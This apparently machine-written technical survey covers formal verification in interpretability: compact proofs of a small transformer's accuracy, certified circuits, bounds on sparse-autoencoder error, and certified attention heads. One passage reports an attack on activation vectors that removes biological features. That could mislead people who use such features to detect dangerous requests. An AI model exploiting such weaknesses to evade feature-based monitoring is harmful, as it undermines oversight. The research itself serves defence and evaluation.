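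Two kinds of program can prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy without any understanding of the model. One always returns 0, which is sound but useless. The other runs the model on as many inputs as time allows and counts the correct answers, so testing half of all inputs can prove a bound of at most 50%. Understanding the model helps if it gives a tighter bound for the same number of operations.

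Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means removing or randomising the parts of the model that the explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the behaviour persists. A proof requires a worst-case ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the most harmful values they could take. If the explained part gives the right answer a margin of 11, and the rest can lower that margin by at most 3, the full model's margin is at least 8 and its answer is correct.

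Because the argument holds for any weights, it also covers a pruned or rounded model with the same architecture. Developers only have to rerun the program, although the bound may drop sharply if compression has damaged the structure that the program relies on. If each input has one right answer, accuracy bounds for the original and compressed models limit how often the two can disagree.

### Three paths through the maximum-finding model

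The model has one head and no MLP, so its logits depend on the QK circuit, the OV circuit and a direct path from the last token's vector to the unembedding. To separate the effects of tokens from those of positions, Gross and colleagues add the average of the four position vectors to every token's embedding and keep each position's deviation from that average as a separate term. For the last token, whose position is fixed, they add that position's vector instead. This gives five tables of numbers.

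| Table | Contents | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| QK, tokens | Score of each key token for each last token | Rises by 1.24 per step |
| QK, positions | Change in the score due to the key's position | 0.31 |
| OV, tokens | Logits that each attended token produces | Own logit 21.7 above the others |
| OV, positions | Logits that each attended position produces | Negligible |
| Direct path | Logits from the last token's own vector | 2.5 |

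The two token tables account for almost all of the behaviour. Setting the QK position table to zero changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, where another answer's logit can be higher than the token's own. All four numbers are that small in about one in 7,000 inputs.

### Reducing all inputs to three distinct tokens

The model is right if every wrong answer's logit is lower than the right answer's. Leaving aside the direct path and the positions, a wrong answer's lead over the right answer is a softmax-weighted average, Σ v_j exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_j), where v_j is the lead that token j would produce if it received all the attention. The simplest bound assumes that the token with the largest v_j receives all the attention. This bound guarantees only 0% accuracy, because a head that doesn't attend to the maximum can't identify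 it.

A better bound comes from comparing inputs. Take 48, 50, 7, 49, and keep the maximum and the last token fixed. Making the other two tokens equal gives 48, 50, 48, 49 or 7, 50, 7, 49. The numerator for the original input is the average of the numerators for these two inputs, and the same is true of the denominator. The fraction for the original input must therefore lie between the other two. With the average scores and logits given earlier, the answer 48 trails 50 by:

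- 12.4 on 48, 50, 48, 49
- 14.5 on 48, 50, 7, 49
- 16.8 on 7, 50, 7, 49

If positions affect the scores, the plain averages become weighted averages and the argument still holds. A model that is right on both simpler inputs is therefore right on the original. Gross and colleagues call the simpler inputs pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other.

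The program goes through every combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens in the remaining places. For each combination, it tests all candidates for the third token, assuming the least favourable order, and counts those that pass. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 49 and exactly one of the first three tokens is 50. The other two can each be any of 50 smaller numbers. If all 50 candidates pass, 50 tests prove the model right on 3 × 50², or 7,500, inputs. If only 45 pass, the program counts 3 × 45², or 6,075, inputs as right and the rest as wrong.

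In total this takes 178,816 tests instead of 16,777,216 runs of the model, and each test mostly looks up stored values. This is the shorter proof from the first section, which takes about 2²⁵ operations and has an average certified accuracy of 95.3%. Brute force could check only four inputs with that many operations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of tests grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

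The cubic proof's computational advantage over brute force increases with input length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%. It certified 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

The final bound is an average, but the program also records which groups of inputs pass, and the model is provably right on every input in those groups. Users can therefore weight the groups to match another input distribution without changing the argument, though the bound may be looser.

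### Giving up precision for a shorter proof

A cubic proof would still be too long for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for sub-cubic proofs, which don't check every combination of three tokens.

These proofs rely on the fact that attention rises steeply with the size of the number. If the other tokens are well below the maximum, they get little attention, so it matters little which tokens they are. The program treats them as one group and assumes they produce the most harmful logits of any token in the group. When another number is too close to the maximum, the program counts the input as a failure. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the required gap was usually between 1 and 5, and this rule excluded about 6.9% of inputs.

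Wrong answers create another set of three-way combinations, each made up of a maximum, a last token and a wrong answer. For each pair of maximum and last token, the program must find the highest logit among the wrong answers, relative to the right one. The maximum affects these logits mainly through the OV circuit, and the last token affects them through the direct path. Finding the worst value for each path separately is quick, but the two values may belong to different wrong answers.

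Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B. The direct path adds 2.1 to A and −1.9 to B, while the OV circuit adds −12 to A and −8 to B. Both end up 9.9 below the right answer. A proof that takes the worst case of each component separately combines the 2.1 from A with the −8 from B, so it proves a margin of only 5.9.

The mean-plus-difference trick avoids most of this loss because the direct path varies little from one last token to another. Suppose its averages over all last tokens are 2 for A and −2 for B. Adding them to the OV values gives −10 for both answers. The program then adds 0.1, the largest amount by which the actual last token's values exceed these averages, and gets −9.9, the exact value. The first step depends only on the maximum and the wrong answers, and the second only on the last token and the wrong answers, so the program computes two tables of 64² entries (8,192 in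 total) instead of one of 64³ (262,144). If the direct path varied a lot between last tokens, the correction would be large and the trick could make the bound worse.

The program can also save computation because the QK token table is close to a rank-one matrix, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The table's largest singular value, which measures how strongly it stretches vectors in one direction, averages about 7,800, and the next is about 13. The program can therefore use the rank-one part and bound the remainder.

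| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean-plus-difference | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one QK | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one QK, remainder bounded matrix by matrix | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The values are averages over the 151 models. The rank-one versions save almost no computation at this size, and would save a useful amount only with a larger vocabulary and longer vectors. Even then, the OV circuit would limit the saving, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it without multiplying out its matrices.

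### The evidence that understanding helps

The case for compact proofs rests on the claims that understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same proof length.

To test the claim about length, Gross and colleagues counted each proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers it has to look up because the explanation does not predict them. The brute-force proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so it has 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions (64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs). The cubic proof has about 2¹⁴, mostly entries in the three token-to-token tables. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. This correlation is partly built in, because a program has to process every number it cannot predict.

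Better evidence comes from the parts of the model where the proofs were hard to shorten. One was the OV circuit, which Gross and colleagues did not fully understand. They knew that it copies tokens, but not how it copies 64 of them using vectors of only 32 numbers. Gross described something similar in later work on another task in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview with Filan. Whenever he got stuck on shortening a proof, he found that he had misunderstood part of the network. This suggests that short proofs require understanding, but the evidence comes from a few small models and from the people who designed the proofs.

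Comparing the 151 models tests the claim about tightness more directly. The rank-one explanation is more faithful to models whose QK table is closer to rank one, and proofs of the same type gave tighter bounds for these models. In the proof type with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio of the first singular value to the second was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in tightness. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

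When all strategies are compared, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. These proofs are also much shorter, and a shorter description of an imperfect mechanism leaves out more detail. Understanding improves the bound at a given proof length, but the shortest proof still gives a looser bound than an exhaustive one.

### Errors that have no structure

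The main objection to the method concerns the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out. In the maximum-finding model, the QK token table is the product of the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. After Gross and colleagues removed the leading components from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. They call the resulting error structureless because no known pattern limits its effect.

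To show that this noise does not redirect attention, the program has to bound how much the entries in any row of the remaining product can differ. For one model, the methods gave these limits:

| Method | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values | 43 |
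| Bound the product one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

Bounding one matrix at a time requires only a pass over the weights, but it discards their signs. Suppose a row (1, −1) multiplies a matrix whose two rows are both (3, 0). The result is (0, 0), so its entries do not differ. The bound adds the absolute contributions, 3 and 3, and allows a difference of 6. With 32 terms of random sign and equal size, the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times the size of a single term, while the bound allows 32 times. Each further multiplication can loosen the bound by a similar factor.

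Scores are these entries divided by √32, so the true error in a score is at most about 0.33, but the bound is about 17. The score rises by about 1.2 for each step in the key token, so an error of 17 could cancel the advantage of one number over another that is 14 lower. This is why the average certified accuracy falls from 67.5% to 31.6%.

The noise seems harmless. Gross told Filan he thought replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part would even improve the model. This replacement is a form of low-rank compression, so a compressed model can work as well as the original even when a short proof that the two are close fails.

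Filan asked why the program should not just multiply out the matrices. Gross agreed that this would be practical even for a large model if it contained only matrices. But there are nonlinear operations between them, and checking how those operations respond to each combination of inputs can take as much work as running the model on all of them. He compared this to explaining how a person grows, which requires describing the processes of growth and also showing that nothing in the body acts as a poison.

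### Alternatives to the worst case

One reply is to reason about the typical case instead of the worst case. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 32 terms of random sign, it would give a sum with a magnitude of about 5.7 instead of allowing 32. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach and cite Christiano, Neyman and Xu's 2022 work on formalising the presumption of independence. In the interview with Filan, Gross described using proofs for the structured parts of a network and heuristic arguments or sampling for the rest. The result would be an estimate rather than a certificate, and a hidden correlation between the weights could make it wrong.

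Filan proposed sampling the entries of the matrix product. If 299 randomly chosen entries all stay below a limit, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all entries do. In a product with 4,096 entries, about 40 could still exceed the limit, and a proof about every input would have to assume the worst case for those entries. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out how to combine such estimates when several paths through a network share the same matrices.

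A proof can also restrict its claim to typical inputs, as the sub-cubic proof does by excluding inputs with a close runner-up. This helps only if the large errors are confined to the excluded inputs.

Developers could instead change the model. Gross was advising projects on fine-tuning networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Some noise comes from circuits that matter for other tasks, so training can't simply remove it. He suggested handling that noise by replacing random arrangements of vectors with systematic ones. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but checking this requires comparing every pair. Vectors chosen by a rule could have a guaranteed limit on their overlap.

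### Group operations and modular addition

Two follow-up projects applied compact proofs to other small networks. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that combine two elements of a group (a set with a suitable rule for combining any two members, such as the rotations of a square). Their proof uses a symmetry argument to show that an idealised network gets every answer right, then bounds how far the real weights are from the ideal ones. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, which supports the claim about faithfulness on a second task.

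Yip and colleagues (2024) studied modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The model for this task has an MLP, which the maximum-finding model lacks. The MLP's neurons work like the narrow boxes in numerical integration, whose total area approximates the area under a curve. The curve here repeats after one full turn of a circle, so the result hardly depends on where the boxes start.

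As a simpler example of the effect, the average of ReLU(cos θ) around a circle is 0.318, while eight evenly spaced angles give 0.302 if they start at 0 degrees and 0.327 if they start at 22.5 degrees. Gross explained to Filan that this symmetry means the proof mainly has to show that the approximate integral is positive, without a separate argument for each answer.

The MLP proof's length grows roughly with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas the length of a brute-force proof grows with their product. For 1,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that would be about 11,000 steps instead of 10 million. However, the bounds are not very tight. The explanation identifies the boxes, but not why their overestimates and underestimates cancel as well as they do.

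In both projects, most of the computation went into bounding the difference between the idealised network and the real one. The techniques for this step were the ones Gross and colleagues had developed for finding maxima, so they may carry over to other models. The explanations did not carry over in the same way, and researchers had to write each proof by hand.

### Interactions between crosscoder features

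*Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to generate such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a network trained to use a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, to describe another model's activations at many layers. It reconstructs the activations at each layer as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The proof calculates the loss the model would have if this reconstruction were exact, then bounds how far the real activations can be from the reconstruction.

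The bound adds up errors layer by layer, as the bound for compressed layers does. The new error in each layer comes from the crosscoder's description of that layer. To calculate this error without running the layer on every input, the proof treats the features separately. This is exact for linear operations but not for an MLP, where features interact.

For each neuron and input, the proof keeps only the feature that contributes most and counts the others as errors. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias receives 3 from one feature, 0.5 from another and −0.4 from a third. Its true output is 3.1 and the approximation gives 3, so the error is 0.1. A bound that treats the two smaller features separately adds their sizes and allows an error of up to 0.9. The paper uses these contributions, scaled by the neuron's output weights, to measure how strongly features interact.

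The experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction error. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% in one trained without the penalty.

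The paper's bounds for a single MLP layer exclude some possible outcomes, so they are not vacuous. Its bounds for the whole model are vacuous, as Gross had expected in 2025. The crosscoder's reconstruction is another limitation, because even with all features it preserved over 90% of performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. The paper proposes other ways to decompose the computation, including methods that allow several important features per neuron. These could reduce the interaction error, but calculating all the interactions exactly can take exponentially many steps.

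### How far the method can go

In the 2025 interview with Filan, Gross said he did not expect useful compact proofs about large models as companies deploy them. At most, he thought, a proof could slightly shorten brute force by merging nearly identical inputs, such as two capitalisations of the same word. He saw no fundamental obstacle where the stakes are high enough to justify changing the model to suit the proof, but he expected the work to be very difficult.

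He also suggested a more modest use for compact proofs, which is to grade explanations. An ablation test can't penalise an explanation that includes the whole network, because nothing is left to remove. But a proof based on that explanation would be as long as a brute-force proof, which would show that the explanation explains nothing. By this standard, Gross said, existing interpretability research does very badly. One reason is that it often explains only a small part of a model on a small set of inputs, which barely shortens a proof about the whole model.

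Filan doubted that results on group operations would transfer to language, since groups describe symmetry and language is much less regular. Gross replied that the relevant symmetry is more general, because a network that generalises must treat some different inputs alike, such as synonyms, and a proof can merge those cases. The crosscoder results do not show whether this works for language, because their bounds for a whole language model are still vacuous.

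Filan also questioned what the proofs would establish. A bound on average performance does not rule out a rare catastrophic output, or an answer that looks good but is not. Gross suggested proving a claim about a much wider set of inputs, for example that a second model would judge no output dangerous. The second model might be unreliable, but a short enough proof could show people why the outputs pass its test, and they could then judge whether the reason is good. Filan pointed out that widening the set of inputs makes the proof harder. The suggestion also depends on a compact proof about a large model, which Gross expects only for models that developers have changed to make such a proof possible.

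## Certifying circuits and replacement networks

Compact proofs bound a model's accuracy, but most interpretability research aims to show that a smaller or simpler computation accounts for what the model does. A circuit is a set of components that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. They test it by overwriting the values of all the other components, so a circuit is in effect a pruned model. A replacement network is a sparse, interpretable network trained to stand in for part of a model. Calling either one faithful is a claim of epsilon-equivalence, meaning that its outputs stay close to the original's.

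Researchers usually check this claim on a sample of inputs. BlockCert measured its errors on recorded prompts, and Somani's proof about a quotation-mark circuit mostly covered a fixed list of inputs. Verifiers can check every point in a continuous region, but so far only for small image classifiers or for one part of a language model at a time.

### Changed inputs and changed patches

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full model. Overwriting the components outside a circuit is known as patching, and the paper sets two requirements with a tolerance δ:

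- Input robustness: for every input in a region, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's while the other components hold fixed values, such as 0.
- Patching robustness: at chosen reference inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's for all values of the other components that the model can produce from inputs in the region.

Suppose a model computes ReLU(x) + 0.1x for x between −1 and 1, and the circuit keeps only ReLU(x). Setting the second term to 0 changes the output by at most 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust at a tolerance of 0.1. At x = 0.5, the second term is 0.05. If patching can replace it with any value between −0.1 and 0.1, the output can change by up to 0.15, so the circuit fails the patching test at the same tolerance.

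The patching requirement addresses a common criticism of circuit research. A component may never take the value 0 in the real model, and an average is only one of the many values it can take.

To check input robustness, the verifier joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the model and the circuit receive separate inputs, and the model passes its values to the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues use the general verifier α,β-CROWN for both checks, so the bounds can miss the same cancellations that they miss in other joined networks.

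### Finding a small circuit

The search starts with the full model and tests one component at a time, for example from the output back to the input. It removes a component only if the verifier certifies that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

Small circuits are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses:

- quasi-minimal: at least one component is indispensable
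- locally minimal: no single component can go
- subset-minimal: no group of components can go, whatever its size
- cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the model's size. A single pass through the components takes one check per component. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow quadratically with the model's size.

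A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components. For example, a model might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, with each of the three terms treated as a component. A search that patches removed terms with 0 and requires exact agreement can't remove any single term, even though removing both ReLU terms together leaves x, the correct output. The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit, as happens when ReLU(x) is added to x.

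A faithfulness requirement is monotonic if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. In that case, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the requirement is monotonic when it combines input and patching robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and the values of different components can occur in any combination.

The last condition fails in the example because the two ReLU terms are always equal. When both receive the same patch, they cancel, so x alone passes. If they could take different values, x alone would fail too, and the search would correctly keep all three terms. Ordinary multi-layer networks don't meet this condition exactly, because later values depend on earlier ones, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

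A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose component A can do a task alone, and B and C can do it together. The circuit {B, C} is subset-minimal, but {A} is smaller. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. In this example, the smallest blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Every faithful circuit must share a component with each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is {A}.

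If the requirement is monotonic, this method finds the smallest circuit once it has all the blocking sets. With only some of them, it gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. In the experiments, the search for blocking sets stopped at sets of three components, and some circuits from the simple one-pass search matched the lower bound.

### Results for image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues tested four image networks, including a residual network for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). TaxiNet is a real-world dataset from earlier work on verified explanations. The circuit components were neurons in the handwritten-digit task and convolutional filters in the other tasks. The table compares the one-pass search using sampled inputs with the same search using a verifier. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole input region.

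| Task | Components, sampled | Robust, sampled | Components, verified | Robust, verified | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 |

The 100% rate follows from the design, since the search never accepts a removal that the verifier can't certify. The low rates for sampling and the small difference in size are more informative. One to three extra components were enough to turn a circuit that often failed on nearby inputs into one that provably did not. The certified search takes longer than the sampled search, which took less than a second.

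Patching gave similar results. When the search used zeros or averages as patches, between 33% and 63% of the circuits it found were robust to all the values in the patching region. The verified circuits were about the same size.

None of these networks is a transformer, and Hadad and colleagues say the main obstacle to certifying larger models is the limits of current verifiers. A differential verifier might help, since a circuit keeps the parent network's weights and differs from the parent only where patches enter.

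### Bounding the error of a replacement network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to two kinds of replacement networks for language models, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder turns a residual-stream vector into a long list of features, only a few of them active, and rebuilds the vector from the list. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, also through sparse features. Researchers label the features, for example as "mold growth", and use them to interpret the model.

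The verified property is epsilon-equivalence, which means that for every vector in a given set, the outputs of the replacement network and the part it replaces differ by at most epsilon in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between the original vector and its reconstruction.

Ladner and Althoff build the set by choosing a target word in a Wikipedia sentence. They replace one earlier word with a synonym, run the variants through the model and record the residual-stream vector at the target word. The smallest box containing these vectors is the domain for that layer.

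The verifier then encloses each computation in a linear function plus an error interval and subtracts one enclosure from the other. If the two computations are similar, the linear parts largely cancel, but the errors add up, as they did in the joined network for ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.9x). With an autoencoder, only one of the two computations contributes error, because the other copies a vector and needs no approximation.

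GPT-2's replacement networks have 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. For a box of inputs, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature before the activation function. The verifier can therefore choose all the ReLU bounds first and multiply the encoder, the slopes of these bounds and the decoder into a single 768 × 768 matrix, so it never has to represent a set in 24,576 dimensions. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the steps they added to the underlying verifier.

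### The gap on GPT-2

At layer 1, the median certified bound for the autoencoder is below 1. Such input changes also move the model's own residual stream by about this much, so the reconstruction error could be as large as the effect researchers want to interpret. The gaps are larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The largest differences that attacks found also grow with depth, so loose bounds are not the only reason the gaps are larger in later layers.

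Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training reduced the median certified bound by about 90%, to roughly 50, which implies that it started at around 500. A bound of 50 is still large compared with the input box, which in the median test sentence extends at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate.

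A second experiment used boxes in which every coordinate could change by the same amount. The table gives the median certified bound at layer 6.

| Change per coordinate | Original autoencoder | Trained against attacks | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |

For the smallest changes, the retrained autoencoder's bound is nearly three times worse than the original's. The retrained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary vectors less accurately, but its bound grows more slowly as the region expands. The 90% reduction therefore applies to the paraphrase boxes and doesn't mean that the autoencoder became more faithful everywhere.

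The method also works for larger replacement networks. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest for each input. The verifier finds which features are always among the 32 and which never are, and leaves the rest undecided. If 20 features are always included, at most 12 undecided features can be active at once, so the bound adds only the 12 largest contributions they could make. At layer 1, with one synonym replaced, the median bound was 0.225, and attacks found differences of 0.055.

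### Which features survive

Different features can produce nearly the same vector, so small reconstruction errors do not guarantee a stable interpretation. Ladner and Althoff therefore also asked whether the 20 strongest features remain the strongest throughout the box.

A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. For a smaller example, suppose only the top two count, and feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 4 to 6, C from 3 to 4.5 and D from 1 to 2. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 4, so B is not guaranteed to stay.

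For GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder, only two or three of the top 20 features provably remained, even after retraining. The retrained autoencoder activated an average of 13.9 features on the original sentence, down from 74.4, but about 5,600 features could become active somewhere in the box.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The test may also be too strict, since it treats the features' ranges as independent. Two features that always rise and fall together can have overlapping ranges without ever changing order.

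Attacks show that much of the instability is real within the boxes. Across nine replacement networks for five models, the average overlap between the original and attacked top 20 ranged from 0.37 (about 11 shared features) to 0.79 when one word could change. In one example, a sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. An attack removed all four biological features from the top eight, which could mislead a person who relies on them to detect dangerous requests. But the attack chose a point inside the box of vectors that may not correspond to any actual sentence.

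### Separate input sets at each layer

Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from sampled paraphrases of a prompt rather than carrying a set of prompts through the earlier layers. A paraphrase outside the sample could therefore produce a vector outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

The proposed way to combine the separate results into a certificate for the whole model is to prove that every output of one block lies inside the next block's input box. At layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds, so the plan may require retraining the language model as well as its replacement networks.

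### Certified attention queries

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a finding about a single attention head still holds when the vectors of all the tokens change slightly. They certify three properties:

- Top-1 stability: the same key always receives the most attention.
- Evidence mass: a chosen set of keys always receives at least a share τ of the attention.
- Entropy: the spread of attention stays within a certified range.

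As in the earlier comparison of two keys, the bound on evidence mass is tighter because attention weights sum to one. If all the other keys together can receive at most 0.5 of the attention, the chosen set must receive at least 0.5.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues described heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small, both in the first layer, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested the two heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name and found that they differed in top-1 stability.

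| Head | Behaviour present without changes | Certified at radius 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

A circuit that needs both heads is only as stable as the weaker one, and both heads passed on one sentence in 60. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between the heads as invisible to ordinary inspection, but head 0.1 showed the expected behaviour on only 36 sentences even without perturbation. The certificates also show that its attention is fragile even on sentences where it looks right.

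The results for evidence mass and entropy on GPT-2's first layer are less reliable. A sound method can't certify more cases than attacks leave intact, but at a radius of 0.005 the method certified evidence mass in 85.4% of 480 cases, while attacks left it intact in only 44.8%. At least 195 certified cases therefore had a known counterexample. The certified entropy ranges were also narrower on average than the ranges that attacks reached (0.229 versus 0.269). Both results point to an error in the method or its implementation. The top-1 rates in the same test stayed below the attack rates, so this problem does not directly affect the comparison of the two heads.

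### Choosing which head to prune

Zhang and colleagues also used the certificates to decide which attention head to remove from a toy transformer. The model has two layers, two heads and 1,218 parameters, and its task is to find a marked token. Removing either head left its accuracy at 100%.

A common pruning rule removes the component whose small changes affect the loss least, as measured by its gradient. Head 1's gradient was about 50,000 times larger than head 0's, so this rule would keep head 1. But the certificates showed that head 1's attention hardly responds to the input. At a radius of 0.02, its top key was provably stable in 97% of cases, compared with 72% for head 0. Zhang and colleagues kept head 0 because the task requires attention to follow the marked token.

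Under attacks with a radius of 0.05, the model with head 0 stayed at 100% accuracy, while the model with head 1 fell to 90%. When the experiment was repeated with 20 random starting points, the two rules chose different heads eight times, and the certificate-based choice was more accurate under attack each time. Average accuracy over the 20 runs was 84.5% with certificates and 78.5% with gradients.

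This shows that gradient size can be a poor guide to pruning, but not that certificates are necessary, because attacks showed the same difference between the heads without a proof. They changed the most-attended key in 18.3% of cases for head 0 and 5.0% for head 1. The rule also depends on the task. Here the researchers removed the more stable head, whereas in the GPT-2 test, stability supported the claim that a head performs its role.

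### Whether a sampled error estimate gives a proof

For layers after the first, the attention results depend on a linear approximation of all the earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error from samples, as they do in their tests of GPT-2's outputs. They calculate how much the model's slopes change at 30 points in the region, take the largest change and multiply it by a safety factor.

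With that factor set to 1.5, the method certified two GPT-2 outputs that a targeted attack then changed. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, and the attacks changed no more certified outputs. The larger factor reduced the share of outputs certified at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. But raising the factor until known attacks fail does not prove that it is large enough for other inputs.

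The attention tests contain a similar contradiction. In the last layer of a four-layer toy model, the method certified top-1 stability at a radius of 0.005 in 34 of 40 cases (85%), but only 32 (80%) survived attacks, so at least two of the certificates were false.

A sound method needs an error estimate that is never below the true error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the estimate is safe because a proved upper bound on the error is always larger, but this does not establish soundness. If the true error is 3 and the proved bound is 100, an estimate of 1.3 is below the bound but still too small.

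Samples could support a statistical certificate instead. If the 30 points are drawn independently from one distribution, then with about 96% confidence, at most 10% of further points from it will exceed the largest value in the sample. This claim would need no safety factor but would not cover every input in the region.
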